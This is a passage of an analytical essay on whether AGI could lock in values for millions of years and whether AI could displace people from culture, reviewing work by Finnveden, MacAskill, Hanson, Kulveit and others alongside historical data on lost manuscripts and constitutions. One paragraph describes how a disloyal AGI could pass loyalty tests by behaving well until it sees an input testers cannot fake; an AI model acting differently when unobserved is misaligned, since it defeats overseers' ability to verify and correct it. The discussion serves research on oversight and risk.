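Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest briefing many copies in different ways. Suppose the regime starts nine copies of the AGI to decide whether copied people can vote. Some first hear about a politician who made two million copies of herself in the week before an election, and the others first hear about copied people who have lived apart from their originals for a century and raised families. Eventually all nine hear the same facts. If they agree, the order probably didn't matter. If the ones who first heard about the politician want to deny copied people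 the vote and the others want to grant it, the regime has reason to distrust both answers. The nine can then debate the question and advise on how to brief further copies. They might settle on a rule that a copied person can vote after eighteen years of separate life.

The regime can check this rule by accurately summarizing it to another copy of the AGI that has heard nothing else. If that copy is sure that the founders would have forbidden the rule, the better-informed copies may have drifted, or they may have learned something that would have changed the founders' minds. The regime can tell the difference only if the founders said which changes of mind they would accept. If the dispute continues, the regime can choose an unsatisfying but safe answer, such as dividing one vote among all the copies of a person.

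This would take little computing time. The larger drawback is that some arbitrariness would remain, because a majority vote corrects only random differences between the copies. All nine started from the same weights, so they would share any unnoticed bias in the original AGI. The founders also never had a view about copied minds, so the regime would be enforcing the AGI's best extension of their views. That may be what they wanted when they approved it, but it is a weaker kind of preservation than storing a text.

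A regime can't start nine copies of the founders' AGI to settle every minor dispute. Its everyday systems need experience, which might make their values drift. It could regularly reset them to a thoroughly tested state, but they would lose whatever they had learned since. For long tasks such as research, Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervisors that spend much less time on the problem and have to approve every new idea. This would presumably slow research and lead the supervisors to reject some good ideas that are hard to explain.

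Testers could also put an AGI through simulated emergencies to see whether it stays loyal. A disloyal AGI might behave well until it saw something that testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. The regime could supervise an AGI whenever something like this appeared, or use tools that read its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop highly transparent AGI. They also acknowledge that it would be seriously wrong to reset and test human minds in some of these ways, and that it might be wrong to do so to AI systems too.

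Finally, the regime could avoid whatever might make its values drift. If some argument reliably made its AGI systems disagree, it could train simpler systems to recognise the argument and keep the others from seeing it. It could go further and halt philosophy, then technology, and eventually all social change. Even incoherent values could then last, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. The case for millions of years of stability is therefore strongest for a society that has stopped thinking about its values. But a society that stopped its technology too early could not leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. It would also give up any moral learning that its founders might have welcomed.

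### Other ways for values to last

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several ways values could last without a constitution, including immortality. MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or to train an AGI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Biological life extension could also keep rulers in power, though without copying them.

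A totalitarian state lasts only if each leader's successor is equally committed, according to a 2005 post on the economics website Econlib. But as long as the state has freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn from them to keep up, and what those leaders see may weaken their faith. The post concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. Immortal rulers could solve the succession problem, and a dominant institution would have no rivals to learn from.

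Living longer may not be enough to keep a ruler in power. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Copies of a ruler might not be loyal to each other. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a mind would want its own happiness. Several copies of Stalin, for example, could easily end up fighting over which of them was in charge. AGI systems built to share one goal would be a safer choice than copies of a ruler.

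MacAskill thinks that designing the next generation of minds could also lock in values, even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works similarly, it might stop once each generation can make the next one share its views.

People may also become able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer might choose to be certain that their faith is true, so that no evidence could change their mind. Others might do the same under pressure from friends to show loyalty. Someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep wanting this, would have no reason to undo the change. This would matter most if that person held power for a very long time.

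None of this requires one country to rule the world. MacAskill suggests that a country could enforce a permanent constitution within its own borders, or that two countries could have AGI systems enforce a treaty between them. Each side would need to verify that all the other's military and police AI systems were built to obey the treaty, which would take great advances in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally.

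A stable balance of power might also arise in space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it first could keep it indefinitely. The initial division of stars would then have permanent effects, whether people divided them by auction, by treaty or by letting settlers keep what they reached. MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AGI, since the Sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

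### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime that took power without a method for lasting a million years could still last that long by extending its rule in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. In that time they find ways to make another 20 years very likely, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Seventeen of these periods add up to more than a million years. The chance of lasting that long depends heavily on what "very likely" means. If the leaders have a 95% chance of getting through each period, their chance of getting through all seventeen is only about 42%. If the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves each period, the chance is about 90%, and adding more periods hardly lowers it. As with Sandberg and Armstrong's archive, the risks have to shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite.

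Finnveden and colleagues add that gradual lock-in would be easier to start, because the founders could spread out the cost, improve their AGI as they went, and decide later which values to fix. They might begin for selfish reasons. If AGI greatly sped up wars and changes of power, people who wanted to stay safe and influential for even a normal lifespan might have to make society far more stable than it is now. Once they had paid for the surveillance and testing this required, they might be able to keep society stable for later centuries at little extra cost.

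The process can also give people more time to reflect. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" for a society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that a country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then extend the pause if a month was too short. A constitutional convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year while it continued to deliberate. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued against trying to lock in today's best guesses forever.

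A reader, Jacob Watts, replied to the viatopia post that the two processes differ because a government that entrenches itself keeps wanting power, while the motives of people who stop to reflect will change. It is therefore less clear why each pause should lead to a longer one. He also said that a series of constitutions that each last longer than the one before looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. His point about motives may apply to governments too. Leaders who keep power for ten years may no longer want to entrench the same laws, so escape velocity is a better argument that a group could stay in power than that its values would survive.

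### Competition and decay

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, objects that immortality produces neither stable values nor world domination. Cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, he argues, but their values often change, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't age. He doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module. He also doubts that one AI system could suddenly become capable enough to take over the world, the only scenario in the book that he thinks comes close to producing world domination.

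Finnveden and colleagues can accept much of this. They don't rely on immortality alone, and they designed their remedies for an AGI whose values are not in a separate module. They also assume a dominant institution instead of predicting one, so doubts about a sudden takeover make lock-in seem less likely more than they make it seem less feasible. MacAskill, however, predicts that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest. He argues that if AI progress keeps accelerating, even a small lead could soon become decisive.

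Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* explains the remark about software. Programmers keep adding features and adapting programs to new hardware, which ties together parts that used to be separate. Each further change takes more work, until people discard the program and write a new one. Legal codes become tangled similarly, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Hanson asks whether a world government would decay like these or keep renewing itself, as competitive industries do, but he does not claim to know.

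The regime keeps the founders' AGI frozen, so nobody would add features to it. The working systems around it would change, though, and might become so tangled that the regime could no longer act competently. This is a serious problem for a government with rivals, but one without rivals might survive being slow and wasteful for a very long time. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) describes the result as a civilisation slowly rotting while it clings to its "legacy values". That would be a bad future, but its values would still be locked in.

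*On Evolved Values* argues mainly from competition. Evolution selects for whatever produces more descendants, and Hanson expects that with enough further evolution our descendants, biological or artificial, will consciously value having descendants above all else. A government that regulated reproduction would only change what was selected for, since creatures better at winning its favour would multiply. The only way out he sees is to stop evolution with a strong government of the whole civilisation, which he thinks isn't worth the risk of decay.

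Finnveden and colleagues reply that values should affect an aligned AGI's behaviour much less than they affect a human's. An AGI that wanted to protect a religion could plan a war or run a factory as well as one that wanted only to expand, because it would understand that winning helps the religion. Competition would then do little to favour one set of values over another. But an institution eventually has to spend something on what it values, which weakens the argument. If it builds temples while its rivals build spacecraft, it will fall behind. It can avoid this if it has no rivals or can delay building temples until the expansion is over.

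In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, very strong cooperation between states, and a large advantage for defenders. Suppose competition determines the future whenever all three are missing. If world government has a 50% chance, cooperation has a 50% chance without a world government, and defensive advantage has a 50% chance without either, then the probability that competition determines the future is at least 12.5%, the probability that all three are missing. Assadi also points out that a world government could last a million years and still cover only about a thousandth of the future if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years.

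Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), likewise thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. Technology could largely eliminate death, natural disasters and governments' inability to monitor their subjects, but governments might still attack each other. He thinks this competition could end if the first developer of advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Otherwise, the long-run outcome might still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings would take over most of the galaxy, resulting in a kind of lock-in with values that nobody had chosen.

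Hanson had expected a world government to decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. In his later *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. He thinks one could arise from futarchy, a system in which the public sets goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. This brings him closer to Finnveden and colleagues on whether the scenario is feasible.

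### Distant stars and converging morals

Spreading to other stars would protect an institution from the death of the Sun, but it would weaken one of the best defences against drift. Finnveden and colleagues prefer that one central authority interpret the constitution, because other AGI systems then only have to show that they are trying to follow its rulings. Separate interpreters could slowly come to disagree and might eventually fight. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a colony on the far side might wait 200,000 years for an answer.

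They suggest that every expedition could carry its own copy of the original values and a fixed procedure for settling differences when two colonies meet. This works if each colony can contain drift on its own, which makes premise 3 more important. A more cautious institution could settle only a few nearby stars, where messages would arrive within a few years, but it would give up most of the galaxy, possibly to someone else.

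A dominant institution from Earth might also eventually meet aliens, and it could not have prevented them from arming themselves. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that lock-in can't be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think the first meeting is probably billions of years away. This is a good reason to doubt a trillion years of stability, but it doesn't weaken the claim about millions of years.

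Moral convergence raises a different problem. If there are moral truths that any sufficiently thoughtful mind would find and accept, institutions that kept studying philosophy would end up with similar values wherever they started. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this could happen and that their claim would then be false for such institutions, since only those that refused to study philosophy could hold on to a wide variety of values.

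### From feasible to likely

Even if every premise is true, people may never build such an institution. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would want to create one that they could not later change. The founders would also have to agree on its goals with other powerful groups, which Finnveden and colleagues consider a bigger obstacle than the cost. AGI might make agreement easier, because rivals could hand enforcement of a compromise to a system that neither side could corrupt.

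Another general argument is that lock-in becomes likely given enough time, because a society that leaves its future open could still lock itself in during any later year and then couldn't reverse it. If the chance of lock-in were 1 in 10,000 each year, the probability of it happening would be about 63% within 10,000 years and over 99% within 50,000 years. Karnofsky makes a similar argument, though he says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in.

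The argument fails if the yearly chance of lock-in keeps falling quickly enough, for instance because people keep improving safeguards against it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if the chance became permanently very low, society would already have stabilised at least one of its features. That is true, but a lasting ban on permanent regimes would restrict society much less than a permanent regime would.

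MacAskill goes further than Finnveden and colleagues and calls lasting effects from events in our lifetimes "reasonably likely". He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. He also thinks it fairly likely that some people will try to control the future once AGI makes this possible, because rulers have often tried to entrench themselves. These people would have stronger motives than past rulers, since they could expect to enjoy their power for much longer. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He bases this estimate on his own judgement rather than deriving it from probabilities for the separate mechanisms.

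## The argument that culture could stop depending on people

Machines could take over culture one role at a time without anyone planning it, whereas a permanent constitution needs founders. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such a takeover is possible and would be dangerous, because culture has so far depended on people, which has limited how much it can harm them.

### Machine heirs and a third replicator

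As early as 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would inherit human culture and develop it further without human bodies. He welcomed this prospect, and we discuss whether people should in a later section.

The psychologist Susan Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, reached a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. She uses "replicator" to mean information that evolves because something copies it. Genes were the first replicator. The second emerged when our ancestors began to imitate each other. It was memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for the songs, skills, stories and habits that people copy. Blackmore argued that computers were starting to create a third replicator, digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. She called its units "temes". Her page *Tremes*, which uses a later spelling, dates the proposal to a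 lecture she gave in 2008.

Blackmore acknowledged that people still did most of the varying and selecting in 2010. Her examples of machines doing it were search engines, which compiled a new list of pages for every request, and programs that recombined old texts into new essays. She expected the human share to shrink until people might do little more than supply energy, like the mitochondria that larger cells once absorbed.

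Many researchers deny that memes are replicators, because people usually rebuild an idea in their own way instead of copying it exactly. This objection only slightly weakens the 2025 argument, which takes its account of culture largely from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who also reject memes. The argument assumes only that some cultural variants spread more than others and that their success has depended on people.

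### Why ruinous ideas have tended to die out

A diet that slowly makes people ill may spread for a while because people expect great benefits from it, but only its followers can pass it on, and they look worse every year. A village that adopted it would also do worse than its neighbours, and might eventually copy them or lose its land to them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to culture in general. A cultural variant has to appeal to individuals, whether by being useful, by moving them or by exploiting their biases. It also has to avoid ruining the community that carries it, because communities compete. Recipes, crafts, money and ways of settling disputes spread along with the groups they help, while ideas that wreck a group tend to disappear when it fails. The paper compares this to natural selection, which produced pleasure in eating and pain that prevents injury, even though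 it does not aim at animals' welfare. People add some protection by teaching, and by criticising and moderating what others say.

This protection is incomplete. A harmful custom can last if it brings some compensating benefit, and an ideology can last by directing its violence at outsiders. The argument is only that there has been a limit to how much a culture could harm the people who carry it.

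Earlier technologies left that limit in place. A printing press can produce ten thousand copies of the diet book, but people still have to buy it, follow it and recommend it. AI could take over all these roles except eating the food. One system could write the meal plans, another could recommend them, and a third could summarise them for systems that write more, all without getting ill. According to the paper, AI is the first technology that could replace human thought in all the roles it plays in cultural evolution. People's contribution to culture is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a culture without human carriers.

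### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since illustrated the limit with a catastrophe in what is now South Africa. In 1856 a Xhosa girl called Nongqawuse reported that two strangers, who gave the names of men long dead, had spoken to her by a river. They said that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the Xhosa slaughtered their cattle and stopped planting. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, at least as many left home to look for food, and the colonial government gave away almost all the remaining Xhosa land. Kulveit argues that nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that carried it.

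The numbers are sound, although the Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. Peires wrote in 1987 that most Xhosa blamed the disaster on a plot by the colonial governor, Sir George Grey, to fool their ancestors, so the prophecy seems to have lost its following. But the Xhosa survived as a people, and millions live in South Africa now. A likelier reason for the prophecy's end is that the promised days came and the dead did not rise. By then the Xhosa had already killed their cattle, so seeing the prophecy fail came too late to help them. People could still compare predictions with what happens if machines made the predictions.

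The Xhosa had already lost a series of wars and much of their land when the prophecy came. Lungsickness, a cattle disease, had arrived on a ship in 1853, and Peires thinks the movement could not have happened without it. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Some owners had begun slaughtering their herds before the disease could kill them, and at least five other prophets were active in 1855. The historian JJ Klaas, in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, argues that the cattle-killing was an attempt to stop the disease. If so, the episode is partly a case of desperate people choosing among bad options, and less clearly a case of an idea taking over the people who held it. It still shows that most of a society can be persuaded to destroy what it lives on.

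### How a harmful idea could start to spread

Kulveit compares the limit on culture to one on disease. An infection that quickly kills its hosts has few chances to spread. But if it lives mainly in another species, it can be deadly to people and remain just as common. By the same reasoning, an idea that spread mainly between AI systems could be very bad for people without dying out.

Some invented numbers, which none of these writers uses, can make the comparison more precise. Suppose that each copy of the diet leads on average to 0.8 new copies when people pass it on and to 1.5 when AI systems do. If AI carries a share *a* of all transmission, the average number of new copies is

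$$R=0.8(1-a)+1.5a=0.8+0.7a$$

The diet spreads if *R* is above 1, which happens once *a* exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If only people passed it on, about 107 of 1,000 initial copies would remain after ten rounds. If AI carried 20% of transmission, there would be about 540, so the diet would still die out, but more slowly. At 40%, there would be about 2,160. The absence of harm as AI's share rose from zero to 25% could therefore be a very poor guide to what would happen as it rose to 50%.

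The threshold depends on the two rates. If AI systems produced 1.1 new copies instead of 1.5, they would have to carry 67% of transmission. If they produced 0.5, because their makers had trained them to warn people about bad diets, the diet would die out faster the more AI was involved. The calculation assumes that AI passes on harmful ideas more readily than people do, which is the point in dispute.

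The calculation also holds the rates fixed, although they can change when people warn each other or companies retrain their models. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, stresses that beliefs and practices depend on each other, so a diet's chances of spreading also depend on what else people believe about food and medicine. Finally, the calculation assumes that the two channels mix completely. If AI systems copied mostly from each other, the diet could multiply among them, whatever their overall share, while it faded among people. Those copies might do no harm, because only software would read them.

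This points to a gap in the disease comparison. Removing a limit on harm does not create pressure to cause harm, and ideas that spread among machines might not affect people at all. Kulveit answers that people have resources worth attracting, so he expects ideas to succeed if they persuade people to put money and effort into spreading them further through AI. He doesn't think mass self-destruction is the most likely danger.

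### Why people might hand culture over

AI can supply affection, patience and understanding that many people can't easily get from others, as well as teaching and therapy on a scale that human professionals can't match. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI stories and pictures were widely used before they equalled the best human work, because they were cheap and could be tailored to one person.

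Once many people use AI for conversation and entertainment, those who avoid it miss more and more of what others talk about. Some parts of culture might become almost inaccessible without AI, much as courts are hard to use without a lawyer. Societies are also slow to develop what the paper calls cultural antibodies, a shared awareness of a new medium's dangers. People took decades to become wary of spam and addictive feeds, and they have had much less time to adjust to convincing fake videos or artificial romantic partners.

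As AI's role grows, selection could begin to favour ideas that AI systems can easily interpret and pass on. AI output can also enter the training data of later models, as happened with "Sydney", a chatbot persona that a later section describes.

The paper treats faster cultural change as a separate danger. Websites already show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that holds their attention longer. AI could test stories, slogans and moral arguments this way on a far larger scale. This could do harm even if human taste alone decided what spread, because the tests would favor whatever people are worst at resisting. Customs that developed over centuries to balance competing interests could give way to something more immediately attractive.

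Speed would also make it harder to learn from experience. If the harmful diet takes ten years to make people ill, and diets change every six months, people will have tried twenty by the time they fall ill and may never find out which one caused it.

### Losing influence and losing the benefits

Under what the paper calls relative disempowerment, human culture thrives but matters less. The paper compares this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and strengthen ties between tribes, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Humanity as a whole could similarly have more and better art than ever while AI systems determined the direction of culture. The comparison is imperfect, since conquest did much of the marginalising in North America. The paper doesn't present relative disempowerment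 as obviously bad in itself, but argues that it would make harmful trends harder for people to correct.

In absolute disempowerment, people lose the benefits as well. Culture might change too fast for them to follow, until they could neither understand nor enjoy most of it. Or it might become actively harmful, with networks of AI systems using people as resources in ideological struggles that people barely understand. An ideology hostile to humanity could last much longer if it no longer needed human supporters.

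Relative disempowerment would become absolute, and people would lose the benefits of culture, only if machine culture took their attention, money or political power. If AI systems only exchanged incomprehensible songs among themselves, people could ignore them and keep singing their own. The paper's case that people would suffer such losses rests partly on its chapters on the economy and the state, which describe people losing their wages and governments no longer needing their taxes.

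### Losing the people one argues with

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper that builds on this argument, divides the process into three kinds of displacement. In production, cheap and personalised AI works take attention and income from human creators. In selection, AI systems decide which works and ideas reach which people. In participation, AI companions, therapists and tutors replace the people with whom we form and test our beliefs. Sahoo considers this third displacement the most profound.

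The diet example suggests why. If AI only writes the meal plans, people can still stop following them. If AI also chooses what they read, they may see little else. And if they talk mainly to an AI companion, they may also lose friends who would have noticed they were too thin.

Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean the point at which culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise the change. People who lose a job know it, but those who lose control of culture may feel only that their tastes have changed, because culture shapes what they want. Boycotts, public consultations and elections might then fail, because they depend on people noticing a loss. Sahoo therefore wants companies to need regulators' approval before they release new kinds of cultural AI.

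The paper also proposes an index of human influence that would combine four measures: the share of widely consumed works that people mainly created, the share of curation decisions that people make, how much people talk with each other compared with how much they talk with AI, and the diversity of AI output compared with human output. If a country scored 0.6, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 on these measures and weighted them equally, its index would be 0.5. A large enough fall in any of the four within a year would trigger a review.

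Such an index would partly make up for a weakness in the theory. If capture is hidden from the people it affects, their contentment is no evidence against it, and neither are their other survey answers. Counting who writes, chooses and talks would at least provide some facts, but it would not show whether people were worse off, since a falling human share could be harmless. Sahoo also says that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but supports this only with a work from 2014. The paper is best read as a set of categories and proposals.

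### Models as libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models are closer to markets than to intelligent agents. A price compresses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

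Shalizi (2025), who co-wrote that article, points out that culture has always passed between minds through something outside them, such as speech, diagrams or demonstrations. A cultural technology changes how culture passes between people, as printing did. On this view, people still produce and receive culture, so it still depends on them. Farrell and colleagues add that imitation is pointless without innovation. They argue that people observe a changing world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals, whereas large models only sample from patterns in what people have recorded. A culture made by such models alone would presumably produce little that is new.

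In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. They describe how markets and bureaucracies displaced older, more intimate ways of life and often operated without regard for what individuals wanted. This history casts some doubt on the claim that we have no experience of systems that operate without regard for us. Societies restrained earlier technologies with libel laws, election laws and deposit insurance, though only after sustained effort.

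In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have no drive of their own. Living things must keep themselves alive, and evolution gave them values that help them do so. A language model gets its goals from its users' prompts, so it has no reason to compete with people for resources or power.

Proponents can accept this last point, because selection requires neither motives nor an author. A chain letter spreads if enough people forward it. Blackmore similarly told a reader that self-awareness was irrelevant to whether a new replicator was evolving. The comparison with markets is also compatible with the proponents' argument. Prices respond to human needs as long as people do most of the earning and spending, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when they no longer do.

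Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial systems could in principle acquire the abilities they attribute only to people, although in March 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from doing so. James Evans, who co-wrote their article, has since moved closer to the opposing view. Guilbeault, Evans and their colleagues describe a model as both an instrument for studying culture and "a new actor rewriting it". They admit that these descriptions are in tension but keep both.

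Heylighen's account raises a more serious problem for the proponents, which is that models learn human values as well as facts from human writing. If those values make models less likely to recommend a harmful diet, they could pass on fewer bad ideas than people do, and the 29% threshold would never apply.

### Whether audiences and voters could stop it

Even if machines made everything, people might still be the audience that mattered. They have strong instincts against dying and might own a lot of wealth after AGI. Companies would then compete to offer people AI systems that were good for them, and would lose customers if a system promoted something ruinous. Harmful culture that developed among AI systems would lose support for the same reason, at least where people could see the harm.

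Kulveit replies that wealth doesn't protect people from ideas, because culture helps determine how they want to use it. The Xhosa were able to kill their cattle because they owned them. AI wouldn't need superhuman powers of persuasion either, since ordinary writers have convinced many people to give up money and careers for a cause.

People are probably safest from ideas that visibly harm those who adopt them first. If a few thousand people follow a harmful diet and fall ill, others can see it. It is much harder to learn from early adopters of the belief that humanity should leave its future to AI, because they may live comfortably for decades. Any serious cultural danger is likely to come from beliefs like this one, whose harms arrive late and affect everyone at once.

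Another objection is that governments would have to lose control first. As long as elections continued, courts enforced property rights and the police stopped violence by people or robots, those who had lost their jobs would still have votes, savings and welfare payments, and could restrict any AI system that threatened them. So culture could disempower people only after a coup or an AI takeover removed these protections, and people worried about both long before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment.

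Kulveit answers that people could keep all the protections but change what they use them for. He says the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle if they had held a vote. Voters might elect parties that want to transfer power to AI, and people might leave their fortunes to software copies of themselves that turn out not to share their values. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that companies profiting from AI would have the money and motive to influence opinion, and could use that influence to weaken the laws meant to restrain them.

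A critic could reply that people have always used their money and votes to support ideas their grandparents would have hated, and that we do not usually say they have lost power. The paper concedes that culture forms preferences, and that many past societies would have found modern Western ideas of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible, but it maintains that we can still compare how different cultures affect people's welfare. Such comparisons are enough to condemn a diet that makes people ill, but they help much less in judging a belief that gives away the future while its believers stay healthy and content.

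## What history shows about what lasts and what is lost

A permanent constitution and a culture that no longer needs people would both be new. To judge how likely either is, it helps to know how long texts, laws and attitudes have lasted, and why most of them disappeared.

### Counting books that no longer exist

Medieval scribes copied stories about King Arthur, Charlemagne and other heroes by hand. Some of these works survive in many manuscripts, while others have vanished. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) used a method from ecology to estimate how many have vanished.

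An ecologist who has seen nearly every bird species in a forest many times has probably missed few. If she has seen half of them only once, there are probably many more that she hasn't seen. Kestemont and colleagues treat each work as a species and each surviving manuscript, even a fragment, as a sighting. If *f*₁ works survive in exactly one manuscript and *f*₂ works in exactly two, a formula called Chao1 estimates the number of lost works, *f*₀, as

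$$f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The formula's estimate would be right on average if every work had the same expected number of surviving manuscripts and the actual numbers differed only by chance. But some works were far more popular than others, which makes the true number of lost works higher, so the estimate is a minimum.

Kestemont and colleagues counted 799 works in six languages, surviving in 3,648 manuscripts. Of these works, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, so at least 326²/(2 × 143), or about 372, other works have been lost. That puts the original total at about 1,170 works, of which 68% survive. A related formula puts the original number of manuscripts at about 40,600, of which only 9% survive. Historians who compared medieval library catalogues with surviving books had already reached a similar figure, about 7%.

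| Language | Works found | Manuscripts found | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 176 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 49% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 54% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 77% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 79% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 81% | 19.2% |

The surviving French works exist in more than six manuscripts each on average, and the surviving Irish works in fewer than three, yet a much larger share of Irish works survives. Kestemont and colleagues explain this partly by how evenly scribes spread their copying across works. French scribes copied some favourites many times but made very few copies of many other works, so a single fire could destroy every copy of one of these. In *Modeling the Invisible*, Macedo applied the same formula to romances from Spain and Portugal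 and estimated that about 40% of the works survive, though the margin of error is huge because only 23 works are known.

*On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) used a different method and found heavier losses. It simulated 500 years of French romances, with scribes making new copies only in the first 250 years, before printing took over. In each short period, every manuscript had a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being lost. The simulations best matched the surviving manuscripts when each manuscript was copied about twice on average before it was lost, and when half of all existing manuscripts were lost every 40 to 60 years. In those simulations, about 40% to 50% of works and 1% of manuscripts survived.

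At these rates, a work that starts as one manuscript has about a 50% chance of dying out even if copying never stops, because accidents can easily destroy the first few copies. Works that got past this stage were fairly safe until scribes lost interest. If half the remaining manuscripts were then lost every 50 years, about 3% would be left after 250 years.

When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated data, it estimated survival at twice its true rate. But their model gives every manuscript the same chances, and real copies were distributed much more unevenly than simulated ones. They conclude that chance alone can't explain what survived. The two methods roughly agree that about half of French works are lost, but their estimates for manuscripts differ fivefold.

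The medieval figures show how much can disappear within a few centuries once nobody wants new copies. We can't use this history to predict how long digital storage will last, because a digital archive can replace lost copies automatically, whereas a medieval book depended on somebody wanting another copy.

### Texts that outlive their meaning

The Minoans of ancient Crete wrote on clay tablets in a script now called Linear A. Fires that destroyed their buildings also baked the tablets, which helped them survive for about 3,500 years. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a later script with many similar signs, and showed that it recorded an early form of Greek. Scholars can therefore guess the sounds of many Linear A signs, but they still can't understand the texts because nobody knows the language.

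A regime that stored its constitution with an AGI would have a good defence against this as long as it could still run the AGI, because the AGI could explain the language as well as the text.

People can preserve, understand and revere a religious text while changing what they believe it requires. Passages in the Hebrew Bible forbid Israelites to charge one another interest. Christians kept copying these passages, and in the twelfth century church councils denied Christian burial to notorious moneylenders. In the sixteenth century the Protestant reformer John Calvin argued that moderate interest could be acceptable. Most Christians today have no religious objection to a mortgage, though their Bibles contain the same passages.

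It is hard to say whether the original values survived here. If the rule was meant to protect the poor from ruin, later readers may have kept its purpose as trade changed, but if it was meant to condemn interest as such, they abandoned it. The writers didn't leave enough detail to settle which they meant. Questioning the founders' AGI is supposed to fill that kind of gap.

### How long constitutions last

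Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006, leaving out the United Kingdom. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. Allowing for the ones still in force, they estimated that the average constitution lasts 17 years, that half end by age 18 and that 19% reach age 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives 19 years as the age by which half have ended.

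The average lifespan of a constitution ranges from 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America to 32 in Western Europe. Jones, a legal scholar at the University of Liverpool, found an average of 43 years for the 95 constitutions in his own count, which covered Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

A constitution can end without much change in how a country works. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as ended if someone suspends it or replaces it without following its own amendment procedure. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844 and, by their measure, remained authoritarian throughout. A constitution can also outlast the regime that wrote it. General Pinochet's 1980 constitution for Chile stayed in force, with large amendments, after the country became a democracy. How long a constitution lasts is only a rough guide to how long the values behind it last.

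Elkins and colleagues say most of these constitutions ended because leaders wanted more power than the constitution allowed. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. A leader is less likely to do this if others will defend the constitution, or if it is easy to amend. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina used amendments to remove limits on their re-election, and the constitutions survived.

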